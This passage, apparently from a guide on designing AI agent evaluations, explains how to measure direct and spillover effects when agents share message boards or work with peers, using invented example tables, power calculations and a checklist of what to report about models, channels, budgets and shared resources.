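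These definitions depend on simplifying assumptions. One is partial interference, which means that agents affect others in their own group but not in other groups. In an agent test, this requires isolated environments and verified resets. Another common assumption, according to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), is that only the share of treated members matters, not which members are treated. This is doubtful when agents differ in ability, because one strong agent that posts a correct repair may help more than five weak ones. Using copies of one model makes the assumption more plausible.

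### Randomising in two stages

An evaluator can measure both effects by randomising twice. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes the procedure, which first assigns groups at random to a level of treatment and then assigns the members of each group. For the message board, each environment would get a level of 0%, 20% or 80%. The software would then make each agent in it a poster with that probability. Suppose the results are:

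| Chance of being a poster | Readers' success | Posters' success | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | No posters | | | |
| 20% | 54% | 51% | −3 points | +4 points | +1 point |
| 80% | 62% | 58% | −4 points | +12 points | +8 points |

Posting lowers an agent's score by a few points, perhaps because it uses steps, but reading the posts raises it by more. Both posters and readers did better with the board than without it, but the board would have looked harmful if the evaluator had only compared posters with readers in the same environments.

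A company deciding whether to introduce the board would want to know the overall effect, the change in the average for all agents. At the 80% level, the average is 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 62, or 58.8%, so the overall effect is +8.8 points. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) notes that this number is meaningful only for a particular way of assigning the treatment. At the 20% level, the overall effect is +3.4 points.

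Measuring spillover effects takes many more agents than measuring direct ones. Posters and readers in one environment share the same board and server, so differences between environments largely cancel out when the two groups are compared to estimate the direct effect. Those differences remain in the spillover estimate, which compares different environments. With a correlation of 0.129 and only about two readers in each environment at the 80% level, an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point spillover would take roughly 100 environments at each of the two levels, or 2,000 agents in total. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives methods for planning such experiments and suggests repeating the assignment over time to see how spillovers develop.

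### Separating company from computing budget

Other agents usually bring extra computation and text as well as their ideas. A factorial test, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, can separate the effects of these three.

In this invented example, one agent has to repair a program and only its submission counts. It works alone or with three peers that can send it messages. The total budget for all agents in the environment is either 1 million or 4 million tokens. A further control group works alone but receives as much text about the program as the peers would have sent, at the same points in the run. These are the success rates:

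| Condition | 1 million tokens in total | 4 million tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 52% |
| Alone, with text of equal length | 37% | 48% |
| With three peers | 34% | 55% |

A simple comparison would give every agent 1 million tokens. The agent with three peers scores 55% and the one working alone 40%, so the peers appear to add 15 points. But the group has four times the total budget. The table divides the 15 points into three parts:

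- The larger budget adds 12 points for an agent working alone (52 − 40).
- The extra text costs 4 points (48 − 52).
- The peers add 7 points compared with text of equal length (55 − 48).

With equal total budgets, the net effect of having peers is +3 points at 4 million tokens and −6 points at 1 million. The 9-point difference between these effects is the interaction between having peers and budget size. Reporting only the average effect of −1.5 points would hide that peers help with the large budget and hurt with the small one.

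The 7 points include the effect of the information in the peers' messages and any benefit from being able to reply. To separate them, the evaluator could add a group that works alone but receives messages recorded in another environment. Replacing the peers' names with neutral labels would also show whether the agent reacts to the idea of having peers. Every condition should have the same number of simultaneous model calls, because otherwise the groups with peers may also have slower servers.

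Each environment gives one result, so detecting the 7-point difference would take about 800 independent environments in each of the two conditions. Fewer are needed if both conditions use the same tasks and starting files. Zheng and colleagues recommend pairing every group in this way with a control in which agents don't interact. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves and about 400 pairs are enough. The evaluator should calculate the standard error from the differences within pairs, clustering by task if several pairs share one.

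### What to report about other agents

Readers can't judge a comparison unless they know which agents took part in each condition. In one of Zheng and colleagues' additional tests, the runs with conversation used the DeepSeek model "deepseek-chat", while the runs without it used "deepseek-v4-flash". The researchers did not record the exact versions, so the measured effect of conversation may include a difference between models.

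A report should include at least the following, with entries here for the invented repair test:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | 400 environments with four agents each; 400 paired controls with one agent each |
| Models | Exact version and role of every agent; same versions in all conditions |
| Channels | Peers can send text messages to the agent and read its replies; no access to its files |
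| Budgets | 4 million tokens per environment in every condition, including tokens read; the four agents share theirs equally, and an agent working alone can use it all |
| Shared resources | One model connection for all environments; separate containers, databases and networks |

The number of environments matters as much as the number of agents because it determines the number of observations. The report should give both the budget limits and the amounts agents used, since a team may run out of tokens while an agent working alone stops early.

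Single-agent tests need these entries too. Evaluators should enter "no other agents" only after checking the channels and shared resources, because the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation were also supposed to be working alone.
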